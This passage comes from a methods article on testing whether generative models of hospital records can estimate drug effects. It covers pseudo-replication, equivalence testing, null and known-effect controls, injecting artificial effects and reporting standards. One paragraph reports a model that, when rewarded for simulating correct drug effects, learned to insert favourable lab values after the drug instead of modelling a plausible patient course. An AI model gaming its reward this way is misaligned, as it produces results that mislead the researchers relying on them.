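The simulation also forbids dexamethasone in the comparison group, whereas 8% of that group received it in the trial, which should have made the benefit easier to see in the simulation. The small number of stays doesn't explain the gap either, since the simulated interval doesn't overlap the trial's. Because every drug also has only a tiny simulated effect on death, the model's insensitivity to treatment is probably a large part of the explanation, though the study can't be used to determine how large.

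The match with ROSE is even less informative than it looks because the trial tested cisatracurium combined with deep sedation against a group meant to have light sedation. An earlier trial, ACURASYS, compared the drug plus deep sedation with deep sedation alone and found that the drug reduced deaths. The simulation adds only the drug order, and it is unclear which trial's result it should reproduce.

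The match also depended on how long each simulated future could run. Simulations that reach the limit before the patient dies or goes home don't count, so a shorter limit favors futures in which the patient dies or leaves soon. With a limit of 4,096 codes, cisatracurium appeared to raise mortality by 14.3 points (0.4 to 28.9). With 8,192 codes the increase was 8.2 points (1.5 to 15.9), and with 32,768 it disappeared. The researchers had chosen the longest limit before running it, so the result did not influence their choice. Even at that limit, the model estimated a 53.5% risk of death for the 26 untreated patients, of whom 30.8% had died.

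### Ten comparisons in FlatASCEND

Sainsbury and colleagues trained their model on MIMIC-IV data that they describe as intensive care. But most of the patients were probably never in an ICU, since the 303,920 hospital admissions they used far outnumber the ICU stays in the database, and only 2.6% of patients in the full set died.

For each comparison, they took 500 patients who had received a drug (443 in one case) and cut each record just before the first dose. They then generated 200 futures with the drug and 200 with a comparison treatment, blocking other drugs of the same class in both sets. Laboratory results are in fifths of the usual range, so +0.1 means the average value rose by a tenth of one fifth. INR measures how slowly blood clots.

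| Drug and outcome | Simulated effect (95% interval) | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, INR | +0.052 (0.038 to 0.066) | Right |
| Steroid, blood sugar | +0.119 (0.104 to 0.133) | Right |
| Furosemide rather than spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 (−0.071 to −0.050) | Right |
| Diuretic, potassium | −0.040 (−0.050 to −0.030) | Right |
| Vasopressor, death | +6.9 points (6.2 to 7.6) | Right, as a pattern of care |
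| Statin in sepsis, death | −0.4 points (−0.5 to −0.2) | Right, close to no effect |
| Insulin, blood sugar | +0.104 (0.092 to 0.117) | Wrong |
| Any anticoagulant, INR | −0.011 (−0.029 to 0.007) | Wrong |
| Steroid in sepsis, death | +1.4 points (1.1 to 1.8) | Wrong |
| Statin, blood sugar (null control) | +0.012 (0.005 to 0.020) | Wrong |

The score of six out of ten is generous. Sainsbury and colleagues count the vasopressor result as right because the model reproduced the fact that sicker patients get vasopressors, but this isn't evidence that the model learned what vasopressors do. Four results clearly match a drug's known action.

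Steroids raised simulated blood sugar, as they do in patients, but insulin raised it almost as much when it should have lowered it. Doctors give insulin to patients whose blood sugar is high, and the model reproduced that association. The null control also failed, because statins changed simulated blood sugar when they should have had no effect, though the change was only a tenth of the steroid effect.

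The only comparison without a clear effect was for anticoagulants as a class, yet warfarin, an anticoagulant, raised INR in the same model. The class includes drugs that work in different ways, and grouping them seems to have hidden the effect. An analyst who tested only the class would have wrongly reported that the model showed no effect for warfarin.

Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to improve such results on a diabetes registry by rewarding a version of the model for simulating the right effects. The model got the direction of the effect right in all three comparisons before this change and in none afterwards. It had learned to add favourable laboratory values directly after the drug, without simulating a plausible course for the patient.

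### When 200 patients become 40,000

The warfarin comparison also shows that counting every simulated future as a separate observation can overstate the evidence. With 200 patients and 200 futures each, an ordinary analysis that did this found a very clear effect on INR (p < 0.0001). When Sainsbury and colleagues instead used one number per patient, the difference between that patient's futures with and without warfarin, the effect was no longer detectable (p = 0.717). With 1,500 patients it was clear again (p = 0.0002), with an average difference in risk of about half a percentage point.

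Statisticians call the first analysis pseudo-replication. Two hundred futures of one patient all start from the same history, so they say a lot about what the model predicts for that patient and nothing about the next one. With N patients and K futures per treatment for each, the standard error of the average effect is

standard error = √( variance between patients ÷ N + variance between futures ÷ (N × K) )

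Simulating more futures reduces only the second term. In the running example, the drug lowers the average risk from 4% to 2%. If the simulated effect has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between patients, the correct standard error with 200 patients, and 200 futures per patient under each treatment, is about 0.31 points. Counting each future as a separate patient wrongly gives 0.12. With 2,000 futures instead of 200, the correct standard error is still 0.29, but the wrong one falls to 0.04.

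This error can make a trivial difference look certain. It can also make a finding of no effect look far more certain than it is, because the interval around zero becomes much too narrow. An analyst can make the interval as narrow as they like by running more simulations, without adding any patients.

The result with 200 patients was itself a false null, caused by the small sample rather than by model error. If the effect is as large as the estimate from 1,500 patients, a test with 200 would miss it about three times in four. The number of patients needed also depends on the outcome. The warfarin result in the table measures the average INR level instead of a risk, and judging by its interval, 200 patients would have been enough to detect the effect on INR.

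Analysing by patient can reveal effects as well as remove them. Furosemide makes the body lose potassium, while spironolactone makes it keep potassium. The pooled analyses found no difference between the two drugs (p > 0.3), but the comparison within each patient found a clear difference in the expected direction, because variation between patients no longer obscured it.

This casts doubt on another apparent success, the reproduction of a trial called VASST. Sainsbury and colleagues count the trial as reproduced because the model found no difference in deaths between vasopressin and norepinephrine in a pooled analysis (p = 0.70). But none of their eight pooled comparisons between individual drugs was statistically significant, so the model's results would match those of almost any trial that found no difference.

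Even a correct analysis by patient measures only how much the model's predictions vary between patients. The intervals for insulin's effect on blood sugar in FlatASCEND and for norepinephrine's effect in Lyu and colleagues' S-learner are narrow and entirely on the wrong side of zero.

### Missing effects and wrong ones

Insulin is the most useful case for comparing the two studies. When TWICE simulated insulin for high potassium, blood sugar fell, as it should, but when it simulated insulin for low blood sugar, blood sugar appeared to recover. In FlatASCEND, where many patients presumably got insulin because their blood sugar was high, simulated insulin raised blood sugar. Both models correctly predicted that steroids raise blood sugar, a side effect. The models did best when the outcome had little to do with why doctors ordered the drug.

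Warfarin is an exception, since doctors give it to raise INR and FlatASCEND predicted the direction of its effect correctly. But Sainsbury and colleagues did not simulate a drug that lowers INR in the same patients. Insulin's effect on potassium in TWICE also looked right until the researchers tested potassium chloride.

The comparison of furosemide with spironolactone is stronger evidence. Both are diuretics, so orders for them probably indicate similar things about the patient, and much of that information cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Insulin and potassium chloride also have opposite effects, but a doctor would order them for very different reasons.

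Sainsbury and colleagues looked for another way to separate drug effects from patterns of care. They shuffled the order of events in each patient's history and reran three comparisons. The effects of steroids on blood sugar and of diuretics on potassium fell by about half, while the false effect of insulin on blood sugar stayed about the same. This may mean the model uses the patient's history to predict real drug effects but uses a general association for insulin. The test included only one false effect, so it is too early to rely on this difference.

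A simulated effect can be near zero because the model barely responds to the order, or because confounding cancels the drug's real effect. In TWICE, the first problem probably explains most of the near-zero effect of dexamethasone on death. The second may explain the near-zero effect of norepinephrine on blood pressure. If the drug's real benefit added 10 percentage points to the probability of a normal reading and the order's association with severe shock subtracted 11.4, the result would be the observed −1.4. Pantoprazole would look harmless in either case, so passing that control does not rule out either problem.

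A much larger test outside intensive care found that a model can predict treatment effects fairly well without using the treatment. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) collected 9,996 comparisons between treatment groups from 7,207 registered trials. A conventional model, trained on the older trials, predicted the newer results with 21% less squared error than guessing the average. When Koyun retrained the model without any information identifying the treatment, the reduction was 30%. The model had learned which diseases and outcomes tend to show large differences, and the treatment details made its predictions worse.

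A large language model given the trial plans did use information about the treatment. Its squared error was 20% lower when the input included what the trial was testing. Swapping the two groups, which is much like simulating an opposite treatment, reversed the sign of its prediction in 86% of comparisons. But its training data may have included some of the published results. Koyun could check a smaller model on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after that model's training data ended. In those, the gain from including the treatment was 1%, with an interval from −10% to +12%.

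## How can an analyst tell a true lack of effect from a failing model?

An analyst can add a treatment effect to the data and test whether the model detects it. Suppose 70,000 ICU patients were at risk of a complication, and doctors gave half of them a drug that might prevent it. In each group, 1,400 patients (4%) had the complication. The equal rates could mean that the drug does nothing, or that it helped but the treated patients were sicker to begin with. To adjust for such differences, the analyst fits two outcome models, and both simulate an effect of −0.1 percentage points.

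The analyst then makes a copy of the data and deletes half of the recorded complications among the treated patients. This lowers their risk from 4% to 2%, so the copy contains an extra benefit of 2 points. The analyst trains both models again on the copy and checks how far their simulated effects move:

| | Original simulated effect (95% interval) | Movement after adding a 2-point benefit |
|---|---|---|
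| Model A | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.0) | 0.2 |
| Model B | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) | 1.8 |

Model A has the narrower interval, but its result is an uninformative null because its estimate would have been almost as close to zero if the drug had halved the risk. Model B's result is evidence against an important effect, provided the analysis has dealt with confounding.

Adding an effect is the fifth of the seven steps below. In the first four, the analyst defines what to estimate and checks whether any model could answer the question from the data.

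### 1. State the effect and the smallest one that matters

The analyst writes down the patients in question, the treatment and its alternative, when treatment starts, and which outcome is measured over what period. Otherwise, readers could take a neutral result from starting a drug early, as with vasopressin, to mean that the drug never helps.

The analyst also chooses the smallest effect that would matter. In the example it is 1 percentage point, because the hospital would use the drug if it prevented at least one complication per 100 patients. The analyst has to choose this threshold before running the simulation, because someone who has already seen an interval of −0.4 to 0.2 can easily decide that anything below half a point is trivial.

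Without this number, the analyst can't distinguish failing to find an effect from showing that any effect is negligible. An interval that includes zero only means that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be just as compatible with a large one. To show that an effect is negligible, the whole interval has to lie between −1 and +1. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and the limits of ±1 are the equivalence margin. Four invented results show how the two questions come apart:

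| Estimate (95% interval) | Includes zero | Within ±1 | Conclusion if the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) | Yes | Yes | No important effect |
| −0.1 (−1.9 to 1.7) | Yes | No | Too uncertain to say |
| −0.5 (−0.8 to −0.2) | No | Yes | A real effect, too small to matter |
| −1.5 (−2.6 to −0.4) | No | No | A real effect, perhaps an important one |

The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a benefit of 1 point or more and the other to reject a harm of 1 point or more. Running each at the 2.5% level is the same as checking whether the 95% interval fits inside the margin. Many equivalence studies use 5%, which corresponds to a 90% interval.

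The ROSE trial of cisatracurium is an example of the second row. Its confidence interval for the difference in deaths ran from −6.4 to 5.9 percentage points, so the trial did not rule out an important effect on survival.

Showing that an effect is negligible takes a lot of data. If the risk is 4% and the drug does nothing, a simple comparison of two equal groups would pass the ±1 test only about 45% of the time with 10,000 patients in total, and about 90% of the time with 20,000.

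Model A passes this test easily because −0.2 to 0.0 lies well inside the margin. But an equivalence test is valid only if the estimate is centred on the true effect. A model that shrinks every effect towards zero does not meet this condition, so almost any drug will appear equivalent to no treatment.

### 2. Check overlap

Where overlap is missing, any model has to extrapolate. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* notes that overlap is the only causal assumption analysts can test from the data, so it makes sense to test it before building the outcome model.

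The analyst estimates each patient's probability of treatment and plots the probabilities separately for treated and untreated patients. Shimoni and colleagues show that the plot's reliability depends on the quality of the treatment model. In their records of 121,915 people with rheumatoid arthritis, the first treatment model gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and weighting patients by them left several characteristics unbalanced between the groups. Recalibrating the model fixed most of these problems. The plot from the improved model then showed many treated patients with a predicted probability of 1, which means the data contained almost no untreated patients like them.

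Analysts usually narrow the question to patients for whom doctors used both options, for instance those with a 5% to 95% probability of being treated. The result then applies only to these patients, so an analyst who finds no effect among them still can't tell whether treatment affects the sickest patients, whom doctors nearly always treat.

### 3. Report accuracy separately for treated and untreated patients

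The errors that hide an effect can cancel out in the total, so the analyst should compare predicted and observed risks within each group, ideally with the weights that make each group resemble the whole population. If the risks differ greatly in either group, the analyst should fix the model before simulating anything. Shimoni and colleagues say that such checks can detect bad performance but cannot prove that a model predicts effects well.

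The size of the error this comparison can detect depends on the number of events. Suppose the drug lowers the risk by 1 point, the groups are otherwise alike, and the model ignores the drug. Its predictions are then half a point too high for treated patients and half a point too low for untreated ones. If the analyst keeps a fifth of the 70,000 patients for testing, each group has 7,000 test patients and the standard error of its observed risk is about 0.23 points. An error of half a point is only about twice that, so the analyst could easily miss it.

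Cross-fitting makes better use of the data because every patient can serve as a test patient. This lowers the standard error in each group to about 0.10 points, which makes an error of half a point obvious.

### 4. Simulate treatments with known answers

Known-effect controls, null controls and opposite treatments each expose a different failure. A model that shows no effect for a drug that certainly works is too insensitive to treatment. A model that shows an effect for a drug that does nothing is probably reflecting the reasons doctors order that drug. If a drug and its opposite both appear to help, as insulin and potassium chloride did in the simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the apparent benefit can't come mainly from what the drugs do.

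Epidemiologists call null controls negative controls, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. In the standard definition, a control must have no causal link to the outcome and must be open to the same biases as the treatment of interest. If doctors give both the treatment and an inert drug to patients who seem to be getting worse, and the inert drug appears to raise mortality, the estimate for the treatment is probably biased in the same direction. An analyst can also keep the treatment and change the outcome, as one study of influenza vaccination did by using hospital stays for injuries, which the vaccine should not prevent.

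The second condition is hard to meet and impossible to verify. In *Method Validity*, a chapter of a handbook on research with health records, Schuemie argues that nobody knows all the biases in a real comparison, so finding one control that shares them all is unrealistic. Schuemie recommends using 50 to 100 controls in the hope that together they cover the relevant biases. Researchers who can run one design on many drugs and diagnoses can do this, but it is difficult for someone with a single ICU model, who will usually have to choose a few controls carefully and argue that they share the biases of the main comparison. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share those biases.

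A null control also has to be capable of failing. Schuemie gives the example of the last digit of a person's social security number, which is essentially random and would show no effect even in the most confounded data. Controls did fail in a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. It used a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy as controls, and two of the three were significantly associated with the disease.

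A control result near zero can mislead in several ways. The control may be so rare that its interval would include zero whatever the bias. Two biases can also cancel, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls*. And a model that ignores all drugs passes every null control. Bots and colleagues similarly note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that pull estimates towards zero, such as misclassification, and that positive controls, their name for known-effect controls, may work better.

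Good known-effect controls are scarce, however. Schuemie gives three reasons. First, few well-established effects are relevant to any particular comparison. Second, the size of an established effect is often uncertain and depends on the population. Third, doctors who know that a drug causes a problem take steps to prevent it, which changes the effect in the records. The control should also concern the same outcome as the main question, because a model can correctly predict a drug's effect on blood sugar but barely change its predictions of death in response to any drug.

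The analyst should decide in advance what result each control should give and, as Bots and colleagues advise, what will count as null. The limit for a null control has to be smaller than the smallest important effect. In the example, a bias of +0.9 points would fall within a limit of 1 point and still hide almost all of a 1-point benefit.

Predicting only the direction of a change is a weak test. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* predicted that simulated deaths would rise if COVID-19 patients were made older or given higher blood levels of a marker of inflammation or of kidney failure, and they did. But the paper compared the altered patients' simulated death rate with the real patients' actual death rate, so a model that overestimates everyone's risk could also have passed. A better baseline is a simulation of the same patients without the change. The paper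 also did not test a change that should have left deaths the same.

### 5. Add an artificial effect and retrain

Because real known-effect controls are scarce, analysts can make their own. For the example, the procedure is:

1. Choose 700 of the 1,400 treated patients with the complication at random, and change their outcome to "no complication".
2. Train the model again from scratch, including any tuning.
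3. Simulate the drug again and subtract the original simulated effect.
4. Divide the result by the effect added, which here is −2 points.

Model A's simulated effect goes from −0.1 to −0.3, so it recovers 0.2 of the 2 points, or 10%. Model B's goes from −0.1 to −1.9, a recovery of 90%. (The drop is exactly 2 points among the treated patients. For the whole population it is half the risk that everyone would have with the drug, which may differ a little if the treated patients are unusually sick.)

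If each model shrinks all effects by the same proportion, dividing its original result by its recovery gives a rough idea of what that result could mean:

| | Original result | Recovery | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.0) | 10% | −1.0 (−2.0 to 0.0) |
| Model B | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) | 90% | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) |

Model A's result is compatible with both a useless drug and one that prevents two complications per 100 patients. Model B's result stays well within the 1-point margin. No single recovery threshold suits every case. With the same interval as Model B, a model with 50% recovery would have a corrected lower limit of −0.8, still just inside the margin. The correction is too crude to report as an estimate of the drug's effect, particularly for Model A, where it multiplies every error by ten.

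Schuemie describes a related method, which adds events to a null control, an outcome the drug does not cause, such as ingrown nails in patients on a blood-pressure drug. Adding as many invented cases as these patients already had doubles their risk. Schuemie uses a prediction model to place the invented cases in patients who were already at higher risk. Cases added at random would be unrelated to patients' other characteristics and so free of confounding, which would make the effect too easy to estimate. Using the model preserves confounding by recorded characteristics, but not by unrecorded ones.

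Deleting treated patients' events at random is simpler. This lowers every treated patient's risk by the same proportion, so the remaining cases have the same mix of recorded and unrecorded characteristics as before. To add a harmful effect, the analyst can delete events among untreated patients.

An analyst who adds a known effect to test a model needs to retrain the model afterwards. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* describes a study that used 160 negative controls and created positive controls by fitting the model and then shifting the estimate by the desired effect. An analyst who did this with Model A would see 100% recovery, because the shift comes after the step where the model loses the effect.

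The analyst should also add effects of more than one size and in both directions. In the original running example, the lasso moved every effect 1.9 points towards zero, so it turned a true benefit of 2 points into 0.1. The complication occurred in 2% of treated patients, and deleting half of these cases increases the true benefit to 3 points. With the same penalty, the lasso then gives 1.1, so it recovers the whole added point even though it hid nearly all of the original effect. Deleting half of the complications among untreated patients reveals the problem, because the true benefit falls from 2 points to 0 but the simulated benefit falls only from 0.1 to 0.

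One run is not enough, because the result depends partly on which events the analyst deletes and on chance in the training. Auger and Scott (2025), in *Machine learning detects hidden treatment response patterns*, repeated a similar test 500 times. They simulated a trial of 1,000 patients in which three characteristics determined who responded to the treatment, and checked whether a model could identify the responders. It was right for 97.8% of patients in the main run and for more than 90% in every repetition. When they removed one characteristic from the data, accuracy fell to 69.4%, compared with about 56% for predicting "no response" for everyone. A method that passes a test on complete artificial data can therefore fail on records with gaps, which is a good reason to add the effect to the real records.

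The test is harder to run on a generative event model. A complication leaves traces throughout the record, such as abnormal blood tests and the drugs doctors gave to treat it. If the analyst deletes only the diagnosis, the model still learns from these traces. Deleting a death is harder still, because the analyst would have to invent the rest of the patient's stay.

A model with high recovery may still miss some kinds of effect. Random deletion lowers all patients' risks by the same proportion, while a real drug may help only a small group. An analyst who suspects this can delete events only in that group and check whether the model recovers the effect there.

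Most importantly, the test does not detect confounding. In the earlier vasopressor example, 20% of both treated and untreated patients died, so a model without blood pressure showed no effect for a drug that saves lives. If the analyst changes half of the treated patients' deaths to survivals, their mortality falls to 10% and the same model correctly simulates a 10-point reduction. Its recovery is 100%, but its original result of no effect is still false.

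A null control could expose this error. Suppose doctors had given those same patients a drug with no effect on survival. Of the 2,000 treated patients with falling blood pressure, 40% would have died, and of the 2,000 with stable pressure, 10%. Overall mortality would be 25% in the treated group and 20% in the untreated group. The inert drug would seem to raise mortality by 5 points, enough to hide the vasopressor's benefit, which is also 5 points among the treated patients. Real controls never match this neatly, but if an inert drug looks harmful, a similar drug with no apparent effect may be helping.

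### 6. Refit the model to compute the interval

The interval should include the uncertainty that comes from training. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws 70,000 patients at random from the original 70,000, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then trains the model on this sample, simulates the drug, and repeats the process several hundred times. The middle 95% of the simulated effects form the interval. The analyst should draw patients with all their ICU stays, rather than single stays, because stays by the same person are alike. If the analyst tunes the model or uses cross-fitting, all copies of a patient must also go into the same part of the data, so that the model is not tested on patients it was trained on.

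Many simulation studies don't refit the model to each resample. Lyu and colleagues resampled their patients 1,000 times but used a single trained model throughout, so their intervals don't show how much the simulated effects would change if they had trained it on other patients. One training run took about 32 hours on one processor, so 1,000 runs would take more than three and a half years. Ten runs would take about two weeks and would at least give a rough idea of how much the effect varies between training samples.

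Refitting does not solve Model A's problem. If a model makes no use of the drug in any sample, the simulated effect is near zero every time and the interval is narrow. The analyst therefore needs to know the recovery before interpreting the interval.

Schuemie describes a way to include the results of controls in the interval itself, known as empirical calibration. It assumes that the average error of a method depends on the true effect in a simple way:

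average estimate = true effect + a + b × true effect

Null controls have a true effect of zero, so they can reveal only a, and estimating b requires controls with other effects. Schuemie applies the formula to the logarithms of relative risks, but the percentage points in the example are easier to follow. Model A recovers a tenth of any added effect, so its b is −0.9, while Model B's is −0.1. An analyst who used only null controls would find that a is about zero for both models and conclude that neither needs correcting. OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a software guide from the research network behind Schuemie's handbook, warns that if a method is biased towards no effect and the analyst assumes that its error is the same for all effects, the calibrated intervals will contain the true effect less often than they should.

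Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested the method on simulated data, with 500 datasets of 50,000 patients for each type of bias. In most cases, calibrated intervals contained the true effect more often than uncalibrated ones, and the improvement was greatest when the bias came from an unmeasured confounder. Calibration did not consistently correct the estimate itself. Hwang and colleagues estimated every effect with a weighted logistic regression that had no penalty on the treatment, so the results don't show how well calibration would work for a model like Model A.

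Calibration can also produce findings of no effect. It usually widens the interval to allow for bias, and Bots and colleagues note that this makes false positives rarer and missed effects more common. If an interval includes zero only after calibration, the analyst has reason to doubt the effect but still has to check whether the interval fits inside the equivalence margin.

### 7. Compare with a doubly robust estimate and a trial

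A doubly robust estimator can recover an effect that the outcome model has shrunk. If Model A gives −0.1 and the corrected estimate is −1.5, error in the outcome model probably explains the difference, at least where overlap is good. The analyst should also test the corrected estimator on the artificial effect. If it recovers most of the 2 points, the analyst can report the corrected estimate instead of Model A's. Agreement between the two estimates does not rule out confounding, because both rely on the same recorded variables.

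Comparison with a randomised trial is the only one of these checks that does not depend on why doctors chose the treatment. The analyst should match the trial's patients, dose, timing and comparison group as closely as possible, and include a trial that found a benefit if one exists. Agreement with a trial that found no effect is more convincing if the simulated effect can also move away from zero, as it did in the albumin analysis. Agreement adds little if the only relevant trial found no effect but has a wide interval.

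### What the reporting statements ask for

A study that simulates a treatment effect uses a prediction model to answer a causal question, so two reporting guidelines are relevant. The TARGET statement (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*) covers studies that use observational data to emulate a randomised trial. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that develop or test clinical prediction models.

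TARGET has 21 items. Researchers should describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, the treatments, the outcome and the start of follow-up, and explain how they reproduced each part with their data. They should state the assumptions needed to interpret the result as an effect and justify their choice of confounders. They should give each effect with a measure of its precision, in absolute and relative terms where possible, and report all analyses that test how far the result depends on their choices. Cashin and colleagues mention control outcomes as one such analysis. Researchers should interpret the result in light of its precision and the assumptions.

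Several of TRIPOD+AI's 27 items cover problems that can produce a false finding of no effect. Researchers should report which treatments patients received, how the model handled them, and how many patients and events each analysis included. If they rebalanced the data because the outcome was rare, they should explain how and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. If the model gives yes-or-no predictions, they should explain how they chose the cut-off. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. TRIPOD+AI's examples of subgroups are sociodemographic, but treated and untreated patients are obvious additions in a simulation study.

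A paper could follow both statements and still present Model A's result as evidence that the drug does not work, because neither statement requires a smallest important effect or a test of whether the model could have detected it. Both are guides to reporting, and Collins and colleagues say that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. Researchers who simulate treatments should therefore also report the equivalence margin, the size of the artificial effect, and the share of it that the model recovered.

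### How to word the result

After a finding of no effect from a weak model, the paper can describe what the model did but can't draw a conclusion about the drug. For Model A, that rules out the sentences on the left:

| Not justified | Justified |
|---|---|
| "The drug does not affect the risk of the complication." | "The simulated effect was −0.1 points, but the model recovered only 0.2 points of a 2-point effect that we added to the data. We cannot tell from this result whether the drug works." |
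| "The narrow interval rules out an important benefit." | "The interval reflects variation between samples of patients. It does not allow for the model's weak response to treatment." |
| "The model predicts the complication accurately, so a real benefit would have been visible." | "The model predicts the complication accurately but responds too little to the drug to estimate its effect." |
| "Our simulation confirms the trial's finding of no effect." | "Our result agrees with the trial, but this model would probably have given a similar result for a drug that works." |

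"We found no significant effect" is true of Model A but a poor choice for an abstract, because many readers will take it to mean the drug has no effect. If the researchers never tested whether the model could detect an added effect, they should say so: "We did not test whether the model could detect a 1-point reduction, so we draw no conclusion about the drug."

The paper can include a stronger statement about Model B: "If the recorded variables account for why doctors gave the drug, these results are evidence against an average reduction of 1 point or more (−0.1 points, 95% interval −0.4 to 0.2). The model recovered 1.8 points of an added 2-point effect." The results still don't show that the drug helps nobody, because the estimate is an average over all the patients. The condition about recorded variables also belongs in the abstract, where, under TARGET, researchers should summarise their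 key assumptions.
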